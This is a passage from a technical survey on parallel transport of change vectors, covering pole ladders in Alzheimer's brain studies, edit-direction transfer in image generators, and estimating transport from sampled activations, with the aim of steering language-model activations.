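In *Longitudinal Analysis of Image Time Series with Diffeomorphic Deformations* (2016), Hadj-Hamou, Lorenzi and colleagues applied the pole ladder to brain scans from 64 people with very mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease and 72 healthy people. Each person had two to five scans over half a year to almost seven years. For each person, the researchers registered every pair of scans and fitted a single velocity field v, the average change per year.

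They built the template by repeated averaging. Starting from one person's scan, they registered all the others to it, averaged the deformations and the image intensities, and used the result as the next reference. Seven rounds were enough, and starting from a different person's scan produced almost the same template.

If w is the velocity field that takes a person's first scan to the template, each rung of the ladder replaces v by

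v + [w/n, v] + ½ [w/n, [w/n, v]],

where the brackets are Lie brackets. The researchers chose n so that no point moved by more than half a voxel per rung. After n rungs, all 136 yearly changes were at the template. In the patients' average change, the ventricles (the fluid-filled cavities) expanded more than in the healthy group, and the hippocampi and the thalamus shrank visibly, which they didn't in the healthy group.

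A test of volume changes alone found significant differences between the groups in a region of 17.5 cubic centimetres. A test of the full transported vectors found significant differences in 41 cubic centimetres, including parts of the caudate nuclei, where the groups differed in movement but not in volume change. The second test requires a way to bring vectors to the template, but it need not be parallel transport. Hadj-Hamou and colleagues compared three ways of registering the scans, but not different transport rules. The study shows that transported changes give medically sensible group results, but another rule might have worked as well.

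Other researchers have rejected parallel transport for a very similar task. Fiot, Raguet and colleagues (2014), in *Longitudinal deformation models, spatial regularizations and learning strategies to quantify Alzheimer's disease*, studied the hippocampi of 103 patients who all had the same diagnosis at first, and tried to tell those who progressed within a year from those who didn't. They saw no consensus on how to transport the changes, and they objected to parallel transport because it may distort changes in volume and depends on the path as well as on the final deformation. Their own rule treats the change as a density, so stretching a region spreads the change more thinly but doesn't alter the total amount. For small deformations, this preserves the change in volume and depends only on the final map to the template.

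Size is a similar concern for hearts. *Cardiac Motion Modeling with Parallel Transport and Shape Splines* (2021) studies the right ventricles of 314 patients, using three-dimensional meshes taken from ultrasound recordings. Diseases that overload the ventricle with pressure or volume make its function hard to assess, because its shape and its motion affect each other. The researchers used parallel transport in the LDDMM framework to reorient each heart's deformation, and normalised its amplitude in a separate step. They added this step because parallel transport alone preserves the deformation's length under the metric, and a contraction of ordinary strength for a large ventricle can be far too strong for a small one.

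For steering, this is probably the most instructive example in the field. Transport can be accurate and preserve length as it should, yet fail to preserve an effect that cardiologists care about, such as the share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat. That share corresponds to a model's behaviour in steering, so accurately transporting a steering direction doesn't guarantee that it will have the same effect on behaviour. Correcting the length requires knowing which effect to preserve and being able to measure it at the destination.

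A better metric might avoid the problem, but it would have to come from outside the usual framework, LDDMM. *Riemannian metrics for statistics on shapes* proves that no LDDMM metric is scale-invariant, so none treats a large and a small copy of the same organ alike. It proposes a different class of metrics whose parallel transport preserves changes in a chosen global quantity, such as volume. As with exponential and mixture transport, the right choice of metric depends on what one wants to preserve.

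### One template, one geodesic per person

Anatomists who use parallel transport deal with path dependence by convention. They carry each person's change along the geodesic from that person's anatomy to the template, never through another person's anatomy.

The template is usually some form of average. On a curved space one can't add points and divide, so the usual definition is the *Fréchet mean*, the point μ that minimises the average squared geodesic distance to the data:

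μ = argmin over x of (1/N) Σ d(x, yᵢ)².

At the minimum, the logarithms Log(μ, yᵢ) normally add up to zero, just as deviations from an ordinary average do. There may be more than one minimizing point. For two opposite points on a sphere, every point on the great circle halfway between them is a Fréchet mean. In practice, algorithms search for a local minimum, often called a Karcher mean.

With the mean fixed, ordinary statistics become possible again. One replaces every shape yᵢ by the tangent vector Log(μ, yᵢ) and computes covariances in the flat tangent space at μ. Kühnel, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Space Non-Linear Statistics*, describe a refinement called principal geodesic analysis, which looks for the geodesics through μ along which the data vary most. The tangent space gives the correct distance from every shape to the mean but distorts the distances between shapes.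 According to a note by Harms and Maignant in *Math in the Black Forest* (2018), the proceedings of a workshop on shape analysis, the true squared distance between Exp(μ, u) and Exp(μ, v) is approximately

‖u − v‖² − ⅓ R(u, v, v, u).

On the unit sphere, the last factor is the squared area of the parallelogram spanned by u and v. Two points one radian from the mean in perpendicular directions are 1.41 apart in the tangent space but 1.27 apart along the sphere.

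The convention gives every person exactly one transported vector, but it doesn't remove the holonomy. Suppose two people's anatomies lie on a unit sphere, at equal distances from the template and in perpendicular directions. Carrying a vector from one to the other through the template gives a different result from carrying it directly. The results differ by 2.6 degrees at a distance of 0.3, and by 33 degrees at a distance of 1. Choosing a different template could also change how well two people's yearly changes appear to agree. Using a Fréchet mean as the template keeps the geodesics short on the whole, so the enclosed areas tend to be small. This is a reasonable argument for the convention when the data lie close together.

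The convention can fail completely far from the template. Suppose two neighbouring points on a sphere lie close to the point opposite the template, and their geodesics leave the template at right angles to each other. The two routes enclose a quarter of the sphere, so the same vector carried along each arrives pointing in nearly opposite directions. Human brains presumably never differ by that much, but activations might if they form a closed set, as the weekday loop does. Transport would still give the right tangent direction on a one-dimensional loop, but on a closed surface with intrinsic curvature, neighbouring activations could receive contradictory steering vectors.

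### Sommer's random frames

The mathematician Stefan Sommer developed an alternative that makes path dependence part of the statistical model. A frame is a set of basis vectors at one point, and on a curved space you generally can't choose a frame at every point so that they all agree under parallel transport. *Modelling Anisotropic Covariance using Stochastic Development and Sub-Riemannian Frame Bundle Geometry* (2015) therefore uses the *frame bundle*, where each element is a point on the manifold together with a frame at that point.

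The main tool is *stochastic development*, which turns a random walk in flat space into one on the manifold. One starts from a centre μ with a frame u and draws a small random step in flat space, a list of numbers that determine how far to move along each vector of the frame. After the move, one carries the frame to the new point by parallel transport and draws the next step. As the steps become infinitely small, the walk becomes a continuous random path.

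The end points of many such paths form a cloud around μ. If the frame vectors have unequal lengths, the cloud is elongated, and *Anisotropically Weighted and Nonholonomically Constrained Evolutions on Manifolds* (2016) calls the resulting distributions anisotropic normal distributions. Diffusion PCA analyses real data by finding the μ and u that make the observed shapes most likely. It gives a centre and the main directions of variation without moving all the data into one tangent space.

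Because of holonomy, two random paths can reach the same point with different frames. The statistical model adds up the probabilities of all the paths that reach the point, so it doesn't require picking one frame. According to *Most probable paths for anisotropic Brownian motions on manifolds* (2021), one can also run the construction backwards to recover the flat random path from the path on the manifold and the starting frame.

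The probability of reaching a given point generally has no simple formula, so Kühnel and colleagues estimate it by simulating many random paths that end there, which adds computation. Their method describes how a population of shapes varies, whereas steering needs a single vector for a given activation. One could get such a vector by transporting a steering vector along many random routes to the activation and averaging the results. Where the results disagreed, the average would be shorter than the original vector, indicating that transport is unreliable there.

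### Metric, geodesics and template in activation space

Anatomists rely on a chosen metric, computable geodesics and a meaningful template, and activation spaces may lack any of them.

Brain scans don't determine the LDDMM metric, and researchers choose it partly for smoothness and convenience, so having it is less of an advantage than it seems. Charpiat (2009), in *Learning Shape Metrics based on Deformations and Transport*, treats the choice as an open problem and tries to estimate a metric from examples, because the likely deformations differ from shape to shape. Steering researchers also have a candidate metric, the pullback of the Fisher metric, although it has trouble with directions that don't affect the output. They can test their choice more directly, by adding a transported vector to an activation and running the model, which takes seconds. Researchers in computational anatomy can't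 run the equivalent test, because they can't make one patient's brain age like another's.

Computing geodesics between activations is a more serious difficulty. Every smooth deformation of a brain scan is another image, so anatomists can compute what lies between two patients and beyond them. A set of activations is only a finite sample, and a ladder uses points that perhaps no input has ever produced. Researchers therefore have to fit a surface to the activations first, and any error in the fit introduces an error in every rung. Estimating transport directly from neighbouring activations avoids some of this error, but the accuracy results for ladders then no longer apply.

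Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Kühnel and colleagues took the metric from a neural network that generates images of handwritten digits and trained a second network to predict it. This cut the time to compute a 100-step geodesic from about 30 seconds to about 30 milliseconds. The connection coefficients also require the inverse of the metric, which was more sensitive to prediction errors, so they trained the second network to predict the inverse as well.

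Whether a template makes sense depends on the data. Brains have the same parts in roughly the same arrangement, so an average brain is recognisably a brain. Charpiat found no meaningful mean for a highly varied set of human silhouettes, and no reliable way to match very different ones. Similarly, if the weekday loop were a perfect circle with the days evenly spaced, each of the seven days would be an equally good Fréchet mean. The ordinary average would lie in the middle of the loop, where Wurgaft and colleagues' straight-line steering produced erratic answers. By contrast, the surface of normal distributions has negative curvature and no holes, so any finite set of points on it has exactly one Fréchet mean.

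Steering doesn't need an average, though, because the point where one measured the steering vector can serve as the template. Carrying the vector from that point along the shortest geodesic gives each nearby activation one direction, regardless of the route the model's activations took to reach it. Measuring the same behaviour at a second point and carrying that vector to the same activations would test local consistency. If the two transported vectors differed by more than sampling noise could explain, the cause could be holonomy or a real difference between the two points. Carrying a single vector around the triangle formed by the two measurement points and the activation would help distinguish these causes, because only holonomy could change that vector.

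## Transported edit directions in image generators

In an activation space, a finite sample doesn't determine the surface between its points. Image generators avoid this problem because a generator is a known, differentiable function that turns a list of numbers into an image, so one can compute the image and the tangent space at any point. Edits, such as opening a mouth, are also easy to check by looking at the result. Since 2017, researchers have used these advantages to carry edit directions from one image to another.

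### Analogies between faces

Shao and colleagues used variational autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image into a latent code of 32 numbers and a decoder reconstructs the image from that code. A face image of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour channels consists of 12,288 numbers, so the decoder's images form a surface of at most 32 dimensions in a 12,288-dimensional space. If the decoder is smooth and its Jacobian always has full rank, this surface is a smooth manifold, though it may cross itself. Its metric comes from ordinary distances between pixel values.

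Suppose v is a change to the latent code z₀. The decoder's Jacobian turns it into a change to the image, u = J(z₀)v. To carry u to the next point on the path, z₁, one computes the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian there,

J(z₁) = UΣVᵀ.

The 32 columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the tangent space at z₁. The transported vector is

u′ = ‖u‖ · UUᵀu / ‖UUᵀu‖,

which is u projected and rescaled. After the last step, the encoder's Jacobian turns the result back into a change to the latent code.

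Shao and colleagues used parallel transport to solve analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" In one example, a was the Fréchet mean of 100 blond people with closed mouths, b was the mean of 100 blond people with open mouths, and c was a new blond face with a closed mouth. They found the geodesic from a to b, transported its initial direction along the geodesic from a to c, and followed the transported direction from c for the distance between a and b. The result should be face c with its mouth open.

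They also tried plain addition of latent codes, z_c + z_b − z_a, for opening mouths and for turning black hair blond. They compared these untransported edits with the transported ones only by eye. The two sets of faces looked very similar, with subtle differences, and neither was clearly better.

Plain addition uses the same edit vector at every latent code, which matches Levi-Civita transport exactly if the metric is also the same at every code. The similar faces could therefore mean that the manifold is nearly flat and that its metric is nearly constant in latent coordinates.

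### Is the manifold of faces flat?

Shao and colleagues first tested their geodesic algorithm on an artificial saddle, the surface (x, y, x² − y²). They trained an autoencoder on 50,000 random points from it and compared two paths between (−3, −3, 0) and (3, −3, 0). The geodesic was about 35% shorter than the path that a straight line between the latent codes traces on the surface. This was a rather extreme test, since only about six of the 50,000 points would lie as far from the centre as the two endpoints. The difference was much smaller for faces and photographs of house numbers.

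Even if every straight line in latent coordinates followed a geodesic, the manifold could still be curved. A gnomonic map of part of the earth shows all great circles as straight lines, although the earth is a sphere. (The map gives the wrong distances along them.)

The best evidence for flatness comes from the geodesic distances between 400 faces. Multidimensional scaling places points in a flat space so that their distances match a given table as closely as possible. If some of the eigenvalues it produces are negative, no flat space can reproduce the table exactly. The faces gave some negative eigenvalues, but these were very small compared with the positive ones. Unlike a comparison with straight lines through pixel space, this test detects intrinsic curvature, so a gently bent sheet of paper would pass it. The result suggests that curvature has little effect on distances between these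 faces, though it doesn't show that the curvature is zero.

Shao and colleagues also scored how well each kind of distance separated the four groups of 100 faces (black or blond hair, mouth open or closed), with 1 as a perfect score. Geodesic distances scored 0.778 and distances between latent codes scored 0.764. The small difference is not further evidence of flatness, because shuffled labels would score about 0.752, given that only a quarter of all pairs belong to the same group. Geodesic distances therefore beat chance by about twice as much as latent distances did, though neither did well. For the ten digits in the house numbers, the scores were 0.9025 and 0.9021 with a chance level of about 0.902, so that comparison provides almost no evidence either way.

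The near-flatness may also come from the decoder rather than the faces. Hauberg (2018), in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, took points on a circle, embedded them nonlinearly in 1,000 dimensions, and trained networks to map two latent numbers to the embedded points. The shortest paths should have followed the circle. With an ordinary decoder they ran almost straight across the empty middle, because training favours smooth functions, and a smooth function fills a hole in the data with a nearly flat surface. When the model included uncertainty that grew with distance from the data, distances across the hole increased and the shortest paths followed the circle.

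The same could happen with activations. If someone fitted a smooth two-dimensional surface to the weekday loop, the shortest path from Monday to Thursday might well cross the loop's interior. The fitted surface would be flat, and transport on it would be independent of the path, but we would learn little about the loop from either fact.

Later work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), generators trained against a second network that learns to detect generated images, also suggests that plain addition is often adequate. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, computed the metric at many latent codes, measuring image changes with a network that approximates human judgements of similarity. At each code, a few directions changed the image far more than the rest. Wang and Ponce measured how strongly the principal directions from one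 code changed the image at another, then compared the results with the strengths of the second code's own principal directions. On a logarithmic scale, the average correlation was between 0.92 and 0.99 for conventional GANs. For the StyleGAN family, it was 0.87 to 0.89 in an intermediate latent space and 0.64 to 0.73 in the input space.

However, this doesn't show that the metric is constant. The strengths span five to ten orders of magnitude, so the correlation can be high even if directions of similar strength rotate into one another from place to place. Curvature depends on such changes in the metric, which the correlation doesn't measure.

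### A local basis for diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with pure noise and removing it in many steps, which count down from T to 0. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (a different group from the inventors of dual steering), transported edits between the noisy images x at one of these steps. They used the known map from x to h, the activations in the narrowest part of the denoising network. The singular value decomposition of its Jacobian J gives pairs of unit vectors with

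J vᵢ = λᵢ uᵢ.

A small change to the noisy image along vᵢ changes the activations along uᵢ, with strength λᵢ. The researchers kept the 50 strongest pairs and treated the span of the uᵢ as the tangent space at h. This amounts to using the pullback of ordinary distances between activations.

The calculation involves no labels, so a person has to look at edited images to discover that a certain direction makes hair curly, for example. Transport would save repeating this for every image. To carry a direction from one image to another, Park and colleagues convert v to u, project u onto the tangent space at the second image, and convert the result back to a change in the noisy image. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, gives the formulas

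u′ = U′U′ᵀu / ‖U′U′ᵀu‖ and v′ = V′U′ᵀu′,

where the columns of U′ and V′ are the 50 vectors uᵢ and vᵢ at the second image.

The second formula leaves out the strengths λᵢ, so v′ generally doesn't move the activations along u′. Suppose u′ is an equal mixture of two basis directions with strengths 3 and 1. Then v′ is an equal mixture of the corresponding changes to the image, but the activations respond three times as much to the first, so they move in a direction about 27 degrees away from u′. v′ moves the activations exactly along u′ only if u′ is a single basis direction or a mixture of basis directions with equal strengths.

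The editing step makes the transfer harder to interpret as well. In the later paper, Park and colleagues don't add v′ to the noisy image directly. They use

x′ + γ[ε(x′ + v′) − ε(x′)],

where ε is the network's estimate of the noise and γ sets the strength. The network therefore processes the direction at the second image before the edit takes effect. This could adapt an edit to its new image even if transport did nothing useful.

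### Where the transferred edits worked

The evidence for transfer is a set of example images, without a success rate. At step T, edits carried to other images changed the same features as the original edits. At 0.6T, when the model had already removed part of the noise, the results were less satisfactory.

Park and colleagues explain this by how much the tangent spaces differ between images. They measured the difference as

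D = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ₅₀²),

where the θₖ are the principal angles between two 50-dimensional spaces, all zero if the spaces coincide. Among 15 images, the average difference was smallest at T and grew as generation went on. The more two tangent spaces differed, the more transport changed the direction. So transfer looked best where there was the least for transport to do.

The training data also affected how similar the tangent spaces were at different steps. They were fairly similar for a model trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of aligned faces, and much less similar for one trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs of many kinds of objects. This makes it plausible that edits are harder to transfer between varied images, but Park and colleagues didn't report that comparison.

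### What a single projection assumes

Park and colleagues acknowledge that transport generally requires repeated projections along a path, but they assume that the space of activations h is Euclidean and project only once. They base this assumption on earlier work that found the space locally linear, not on a measurement of curvature.

A single projection can give a different result from stepwise transport even on a surface with zero intrinsic curvature, such as a cylinder. If a vector points halfway between the direction around the cylinder and the direction along its axis, stepwise transport around the cylinder keeps it at 45 degrees to the path. A single projection shrinks the part around the cylinder but leaves the part along the axis unchanged, so the vector tilts toward the axis.

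| Distance around the cylinder | Error of a single projection | Angle between original and projected vector |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.4° | 7° |
| 30° | 4° | 21° |
| 60° | 18° | 38° |
| 90° | 45° | 45° |
| 120° | 72° | 38° |

The errors are the same along the equator of a sphere. A single projection is therefore accurate when the two tangent spaces are nearly parallel, whether or not the manifold has intrinsic curvature. At 10 degrees, the projection is accurate but changes the vector so little that the original might have worked as well. At 30 degrees, it makes a substantial and mostly correct change, so the method is most useful when the tangent spaces differ moderately.

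A single projection also depends only on the two endpoints, so it can't reproduce the path dependence that comes with intrinsic curvature. Successful transfer at step T is therefore evidence that the relevant directions are similar in different images, not that transport works on a curved space.

Tangent spaces calculated at different images can differ even if the set of possible activations is flat. Park and colleagues keep the 50 directions to which the activations respond most strongly, so the calculated space changes if the 51st direction becomes slightly stronger than the 50th at another image.

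In their earlier paper, Park and colleagues offered evidence that the space of noisy images is curved. They added up the differences between successive tangent spaces along three kinds of path. The totals were 10.29 for straight lines, 7.69 for arcs of a sphere and 5.98 for paths made by repeatedly projecting and following a direction. These totals measure how much the tangent spaces turn, which they would also do on a cylinder, a surface with no intrinsic curvature. At step T, straight lines also give the network inputs unlike those used in training, because the midpoint between two independent samples of noise typically has only 71% of their length.

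The same paper applied projection repeatedly while making one large edit in small steps. Following a path this way is much closer to parallel transport than jumping between two images. The researchers tested replacing their directions with random ones and leaving out a step that normalises the image, but neither paper compares transported directions with the same directions left unchanged.

### Using a direction unchanged

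Later methods reuse directions without transport. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, use a different map, which takes the noisy image to the model's estimate of the finished one. They select a region such as the eyes, find directions that change it strongly, and remove the part of each direction that would change the rest of the image. They then add the same directions to other noisy images.

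In a test on CelebA-HQ, each of 15 directions per method was applied to three other images, once forwards and once backwards. Human judges checked whether each transfer changed the same features as the original edit. They counted 91% of transfers as successes for Chen and colleagues' method and 14% for Park and colleagues'.

The large gap doesn't isolate the effect of transport, because the two methods find different directions and Chen and colleagues don't report whether they used the projection when transferring Park and colleagues' edits. They also found that, on the original images, 32% of Park and colleagues' edits changed only a single feature, compared with 80% of their own. Many of the failures may therefore have nothing to do with moving a direction between images. Still, the result shows that a good direction can transfer well without transport, at least between aligned faces.

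Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. They assume that all finished images lie in K low-dimensional subspaces at right angles to one another. The best estimate of the finished image is then a weighted sum of the noisy image's projections onto these subspaces. With a lot of noise, the weights all approach 1/K, whatever the image. The Jacobian's strongest directions then span nearly the same space everywhere, so they hardly need transporting. This could also explain why Park and colleagues' tangent spaces were most alike at step T, although they used the Jacobian of a different map.

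The alignment of the faces probably helps too. Chen and colleagues' directions for eyes look like eyes, in roughly the place where most faces in the collection have them. The directions still worked when a feature's position or shape changed moderately, and did almost nothing to images without the feature. For a face in a very different position, matching the eyes in the two images might help more than preserving a vector's length and angles. *Learn Once, Edit Anywhere* (2024) reports broader reuse, in which a single direction learned for a concept, such as a smile, works on portraits, animal photographs and stylised artwork.

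A fair test of transport would use Park and colleagues' directions at 0.6T, where the tangent spaces differ noticeably. It could apply each direction to new images unchanged, after a single projection, and after stepwise transport along two different paths. Judges could then rate the results without knowing which method produced each one. The test would also need random vectors as a control, because a clean edit after projection may have nothing to do with the transported direction. Park and colleagues found that random vectors damaged images when added directly but produced clean, meaningful changes, such as a new pose, after projection onto the local directions.

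## Estimating transport from sampled activations

A language model, unlike an image generator, usually provides only sampled activations and not the surface they lie on. In *Vector Diffusion Maps and the Connection Laplacian*, Singer and Wu (2011) showed how to estimate parallel transport from such samples. Their method compares only nearby samples, so it doesn't require fitting a surface to the whole set. It works well on densely sampled surfaces, but with many dimensions or noisy samples, its errors can exceed the effect of curvature, and the two are easy to confuse.

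### Vector diffusion maps

The method first estimates the tangent space at each sample by *local principal component analysis* (local PCA). For a sample xᵢ, it takes the other samples within a small radius and subtracts xᵢ from each. On a smooth manifold, these short differences lie almost in the tangent space. Singer and Wu give more weight to the nearest samples and use the weighted differences as the columns of a matrix. The singular value decomposition of this matrix ranks perpendicular directions by how much of the variation lies along them. If the manifold has d dimensions, the first d directions form a local frame and become the columns of a matrix Oᵢ.

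One can't compare coordinates in these frames directly. The decomposition may return "east, north" at one sample and "north, west" at the next, even though the two tangent planes nearly coincide. The next step, Procrustes alignment, finds the relation between the frames. The matrix OᵢᵀOⱼ contains the inner products between their vectors. If the two tangent spaces were identical, this matrix would convert coordinates in the frame at xⱼ into coordinates in the frame at xᵢ. On a bent surface they differ slightly, so the matrix shortens some vectors. Singer and Wu therefore replace it with the nearest matrix that preserves lengths:

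OᵢᵀOⱼ = UΣVᵀ and Oᵢⱼ = UVᵀ.

Multiplying a vector's coordinates at xⱼ by Oᵢⱼ approximates parallel transport to xᵢ. Oᵢⱼ may include a reflection, because local PCA can return frames of opposite handedness at the two points.

Leaving out Σ can change the direction of a transported vector. For two points 30 degrees apart on the equator of the unit sphere, with frames that point east and north, the diagonal entries of OᵢᵀOⱼ are 0.87 and 1, and the others are zero. A single projection, like Park, Kwon and colleagues', would turn a north-east vector by 4 degrees. Procrustes alignment gives the identity matrix, so the vector still points north-east.

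At 90 degrees the first entry is zero and the alignment fails, so the three corners of the triangle on the sphere are not enough to compute its holonomy. Adding the midpoint of each side is enough if the tangent planes are exact.

To carry a vector further, one multiplies the matrices along a chain of samples 0, 1, …, t:

Oₜ,ₜ₋₁ ⋯ O₂,₁ O₁,₀.

The arbitrary choice of frame at each intermediate sample affects the two neighbouring matrices in opposite ways, so its effect cancels in their product. Around a closed loop, the choice of frame at the starting sample changes the coordinates of the holonomy but not its angle.

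Two chains between the same samples may give different products. Singer and Wu sum the products over all chains with a given number of steps, giving more weight to chains whose samples are close together. The sum is large if the products are similar, and partly cancels if they differ. For example, if two equally weighted chains carry a vector to results 90 degrees apart, the average of those results is only 0.71 times as long as the original vector. The size of the sum therefore indicates how reliable transport between two samples is, much like the average over random routes in Sommer's framework.

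The products approximate Levi-Civita transport under the metric that the manifold inherits from activation space, so they depend on the arbitrary choice of activation coordinates no matter how many samples one has.

### Errors inside and near the boundary

Singer and Wu prove how quickly the errors shrink as the number of samples N grows, assuming that the samples lie exactly on the manifold and leave no part of it empty. The neighbourhood radius must also shrink, but slowly enough that each neighbourhood still contains enough samples. The table gives the local-frame error that matters for alignment for two choices of radius, omitting constant factors.

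| Neighbourhood radius | Error inside the manifold | Error near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| N^(−1/(d+2)) | N^(−3/(d+2)) | N^(−1/(d+2)) |
| N^(−1/(d+1)) | N^(−5/(2(d+1))) | N^(−3/(2(d+1))) |

With 10,000 samples on a surface, the first row gives an error of 0.001 inside the manifold and 0.1 near the boundary. Inside, a sample has neighbours on every side. If the surface bends downwards, it does so equally on opposite sides, so the effects on the estimated slope cancel. At the boundary, all the neighbours lie on one side, so the slope estimated by local PCA includes part of the bend. The smaller radius in the second row reduces the error near the boundary to 0.01.

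Aligning two neighbouring frames adds an error proportional to the cube of the distance between the samples. In the theory, this distance is of order N^(−1/(d+4)), which is larger than the neighbourhood radius. A route of fixed length needs more steps when the steps are shorter, so if all the errors point the same way, their total is proportional to the square of the step length. For 10,000 samples on a surface, that total is about 0.05, ignoring constants.

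The main theorem concerns averages, in which each sample receives transported vectors from many neighbours. Some sampling errors cancel in these averages, but they don't cancel this way when a researcher carries one steering vector along a single chain. Singer and Wu tested the theorem with 8,000 points on spheres of two to five dimensions. The resulting matrix had eigenvalues in groups of nearly equal values because the spheres are symmetric.

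### Detours through landmarks

The eigenvalue computation in vector diffusion maps is slow for large samples because its running time typically grows as N to the power 2.81, where N is the number of samples. *Accelerate Vector Diffusion Maps by Landmarks* (Tsui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by choosing a small set of m samples as landmarks and routing every transport through one of them. The running time then grows as Nm². Ignoring constants, this is several thousand times faster for 10,000 samples and 50 landmarks.

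Transporting vectors through landmarks introduces path dependence. Even if x and y are next to each other, the vector travels from x to a landmark z and then to y, and this detour forms a triangle with the direct route. If the triangle's sides have length r, its area is of order r², and by the formula for small loops, a vector carried around it can turn by an angle of the same order.

Tsui and colleagues prove that averaging over the landmarks reduces the error to order r³. This follows from the formula for small loops. Landmarks on opposite sides of the direct route turn the vector in opposite directions. Their weighted average position is close to the midpoint between x and y, and a triangle whose third corner is that midpoint has no area, so the leading terms cancel. The remaining error comes from smaller effects, such as having slightly more landmarks on one side.

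This is reassuring for averages, but the proof assumes that the transport between nearby samples is known, so it doesn't cover errors from local PCA. It also assumes that the landmarks are nearby. With a single distant template, as in computational anatomy, the triangle's holonomy doesn't cancel.

### The cost of dimension

The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the manifold's dimension d, because d appears in the exponents of these formulas. The table uses the radius N^(−1/(d+2)), again without constants. A radius of 1 is roughly the scale of the whole manifold, or the scale on which it bends.

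| Dimension d | Radius, 10,000 samples | Radius, 1 billion samples | Samples needed for a radius of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 10⁴ |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 10⁷ |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 10¹² |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 10²² |

In 20 dimensions, a "local" neighbourhood covers much of the manifold even with a billion samples, yet it contains very few of them. The number of neighbours in it is of order N^(2/(d+2)). With 10,000 samples, this is 100 on a surface but only about 2 in 20 dimensions, and a billion samples raise the latter to about 7. Local PCA needs at least 20 neighbours to span a 20-dimensional tangent space, which would take about 200 trillion samples. In practice one would enlarge the neighbourhood, making the estimated tangent space an average over a large part of the manifold.

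Boundaries also become more important. In a disc, 19% of the area lies within a tenth of the radius from the edge, compared with 88% of the volume in a 20-dimensional ball. If that ball has radius 1 and the neighbourhoods have radius 0.66, practically every sample is close enough to the boundary for the larger errors to apply.

A large neighbourhood does no harm if the manifold is nearly flat, but a fixed vector would then work almost as well. Estimating transport from samples is most promising for strongly curved manifolds of two or three dimensions, ideally ones that a researcher can sample deliberately. Sarfati and colleagues, for example, can generate lists of numbers with as many combinations of mean and standard deviation as they like. The method would probably fail on the set of all activations at a layer.

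### Noise, unknown dimension and gaps

Real activations also lie off the manifold because of noise. Noise here means variation from anything other than the concept under study, such as topic or wording, since a network normally produces the same activation for the same text. Even small noise in each number adds up because an activation has so many numbers. Random noise of 0.01 in each of 4,096 numbers has a total length of 0.64. Two samples with this noise are about 0.9 apart even if their true positions coincide, so a search within a radius of 0.1 finds no neighbours. One has to take a fixed number of nearest samples instead.

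A standard result about random matrices gives the effect on local PCA. Suppose a sample has n neighbours, each activation has p numbers, the neighbours spread out by τ along each tangent direction, and the noise in every number is σ. With s² = nτ²/σ², the angle θ between an estimated direction and the true tangent space satisfies approximately

cos²θ = (1 − pn/s⁴) / (1 + p/s²).

For 100 neighbours in a disc of radius 0.1, τ is 0.05. Noise of 0.001 in each coordinate tilts the estimated directions by 7 degrees, and noise of 0.01 tilts them by 53 degrees. If an ordinary PCA of all the data shows that the manifold lies within 50 directions, reducing p to 50 by discarding the others lowers the 53 degrees to 8. The formula assumes that the neighbours are centred on their mean. Singer and Wu centre them on the sample itself, mainly because it simplifies their proof, but with noisy data this would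 add the sample's own noise to every difference.

Singer and Wu estimate an unknown dimension by counting how many directions are needed to account for, say, 90% of the local variation at each sample, then taking the median over all samples. The estimate depends on the neighbourhood radius. A long ribbon of width 0.05 looks two-dimensional at a radius of 0.02 and almost one-dimensional at a radius of 0.5. Noise also counts towards the local variation. In the example with noise of 0.01, nearly all the local variation is noise, so the count would be far above 2.

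A single median also can't be right everywhere if the dimension varies. Suppose most activations lie on a surface but some lie on a five-dimensional part of the set. With d = 2, local PCA drops three real directions in the five-dimensional part, and which three may change from sample to sample. With d = 5, it adds three directions of noise on the surface. Alignment turns both errors into rotations. Park, Kwon and colleagues' cut-off at 50 directions had a similar weakness.

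If the gap between two clusters is wider than the largest distance over which one aligns frames, no chain of aligned frames crosses it, and transport between the clusters is undefined. Increasing that distance can link the clusters, but the linked frames may point in very different directions. If the neighbourhoods for local PCA also grow, the line between the clusters may appear as a tangent direction even though no activations lie along it. *IDEEA* uses a separate vector for each cluster, which avoids this problem because no vector has to cross a gap.

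### How errors imitate holonomy

Suppose the samples lie near a flat plane in three-dimensional space. The true holonomy of every loop is zero, and the perpendicular to the plane points the same way everywhere. The tangent planes estimated from the samples tilt slightly in random directions, so their perpendiculars scatter around the true one. The perpendiculars along a loop of samples, plotted in order on a unit sphere, form a small irregular polygon. Procrustes alignment around the loop rotates a vector by an angle equal to the polygon's signed area.

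If each of the plane's two directions tilts independently by about τ radians and the loop has L steps, the typical turn is

τ² √(L/2).

For tilts of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) and 12 steps, this is 0.024 radians (1.4 degrees). The formula doesn't depend on the size of the loop. The table compares this false holonomy with the real holonomy on a unit sphere. The last column gives the curvature a researcher would infer from the flat data by dividing the false turn by the area of the loop.

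| Loop radius | Real turn on a unit sphere | False turn on flat data | Apparent curvature of flat data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4° | 1.4° | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.8° | 1.4° | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 7.2° | 1.4° | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 28° | 1.4° | 0.05 |

With small loops, the flat data appear about three times as curved as a unit sphere. Dividing the path into more steps increases the error in proportion to the square root of L, whereas on a known surface more steps make a ladder more accurate. In real samples, neighbouring estimates share many data points, so their tilts are similar and the false turn is smaller than the formula gives. But with more dimensions, there are more planes in which false rotations can occur.

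A good control is to run the same analysis on flat synthetic datasets with the same number of samples, dimension and noise as the real data. This gives a distribution of false rotations to compare with the real result. Data from a rolled flat sheet make a better control because they also reproduce the errors that bending causes in local PCA.

A loop of radius zero, which visits the same activation at every step, is quicker to test but less informative. The estimated tangent space is the same each time, so the test can't reveal sampling errors. Any remaining turn must come from rounding or from randomness in the algorithm.

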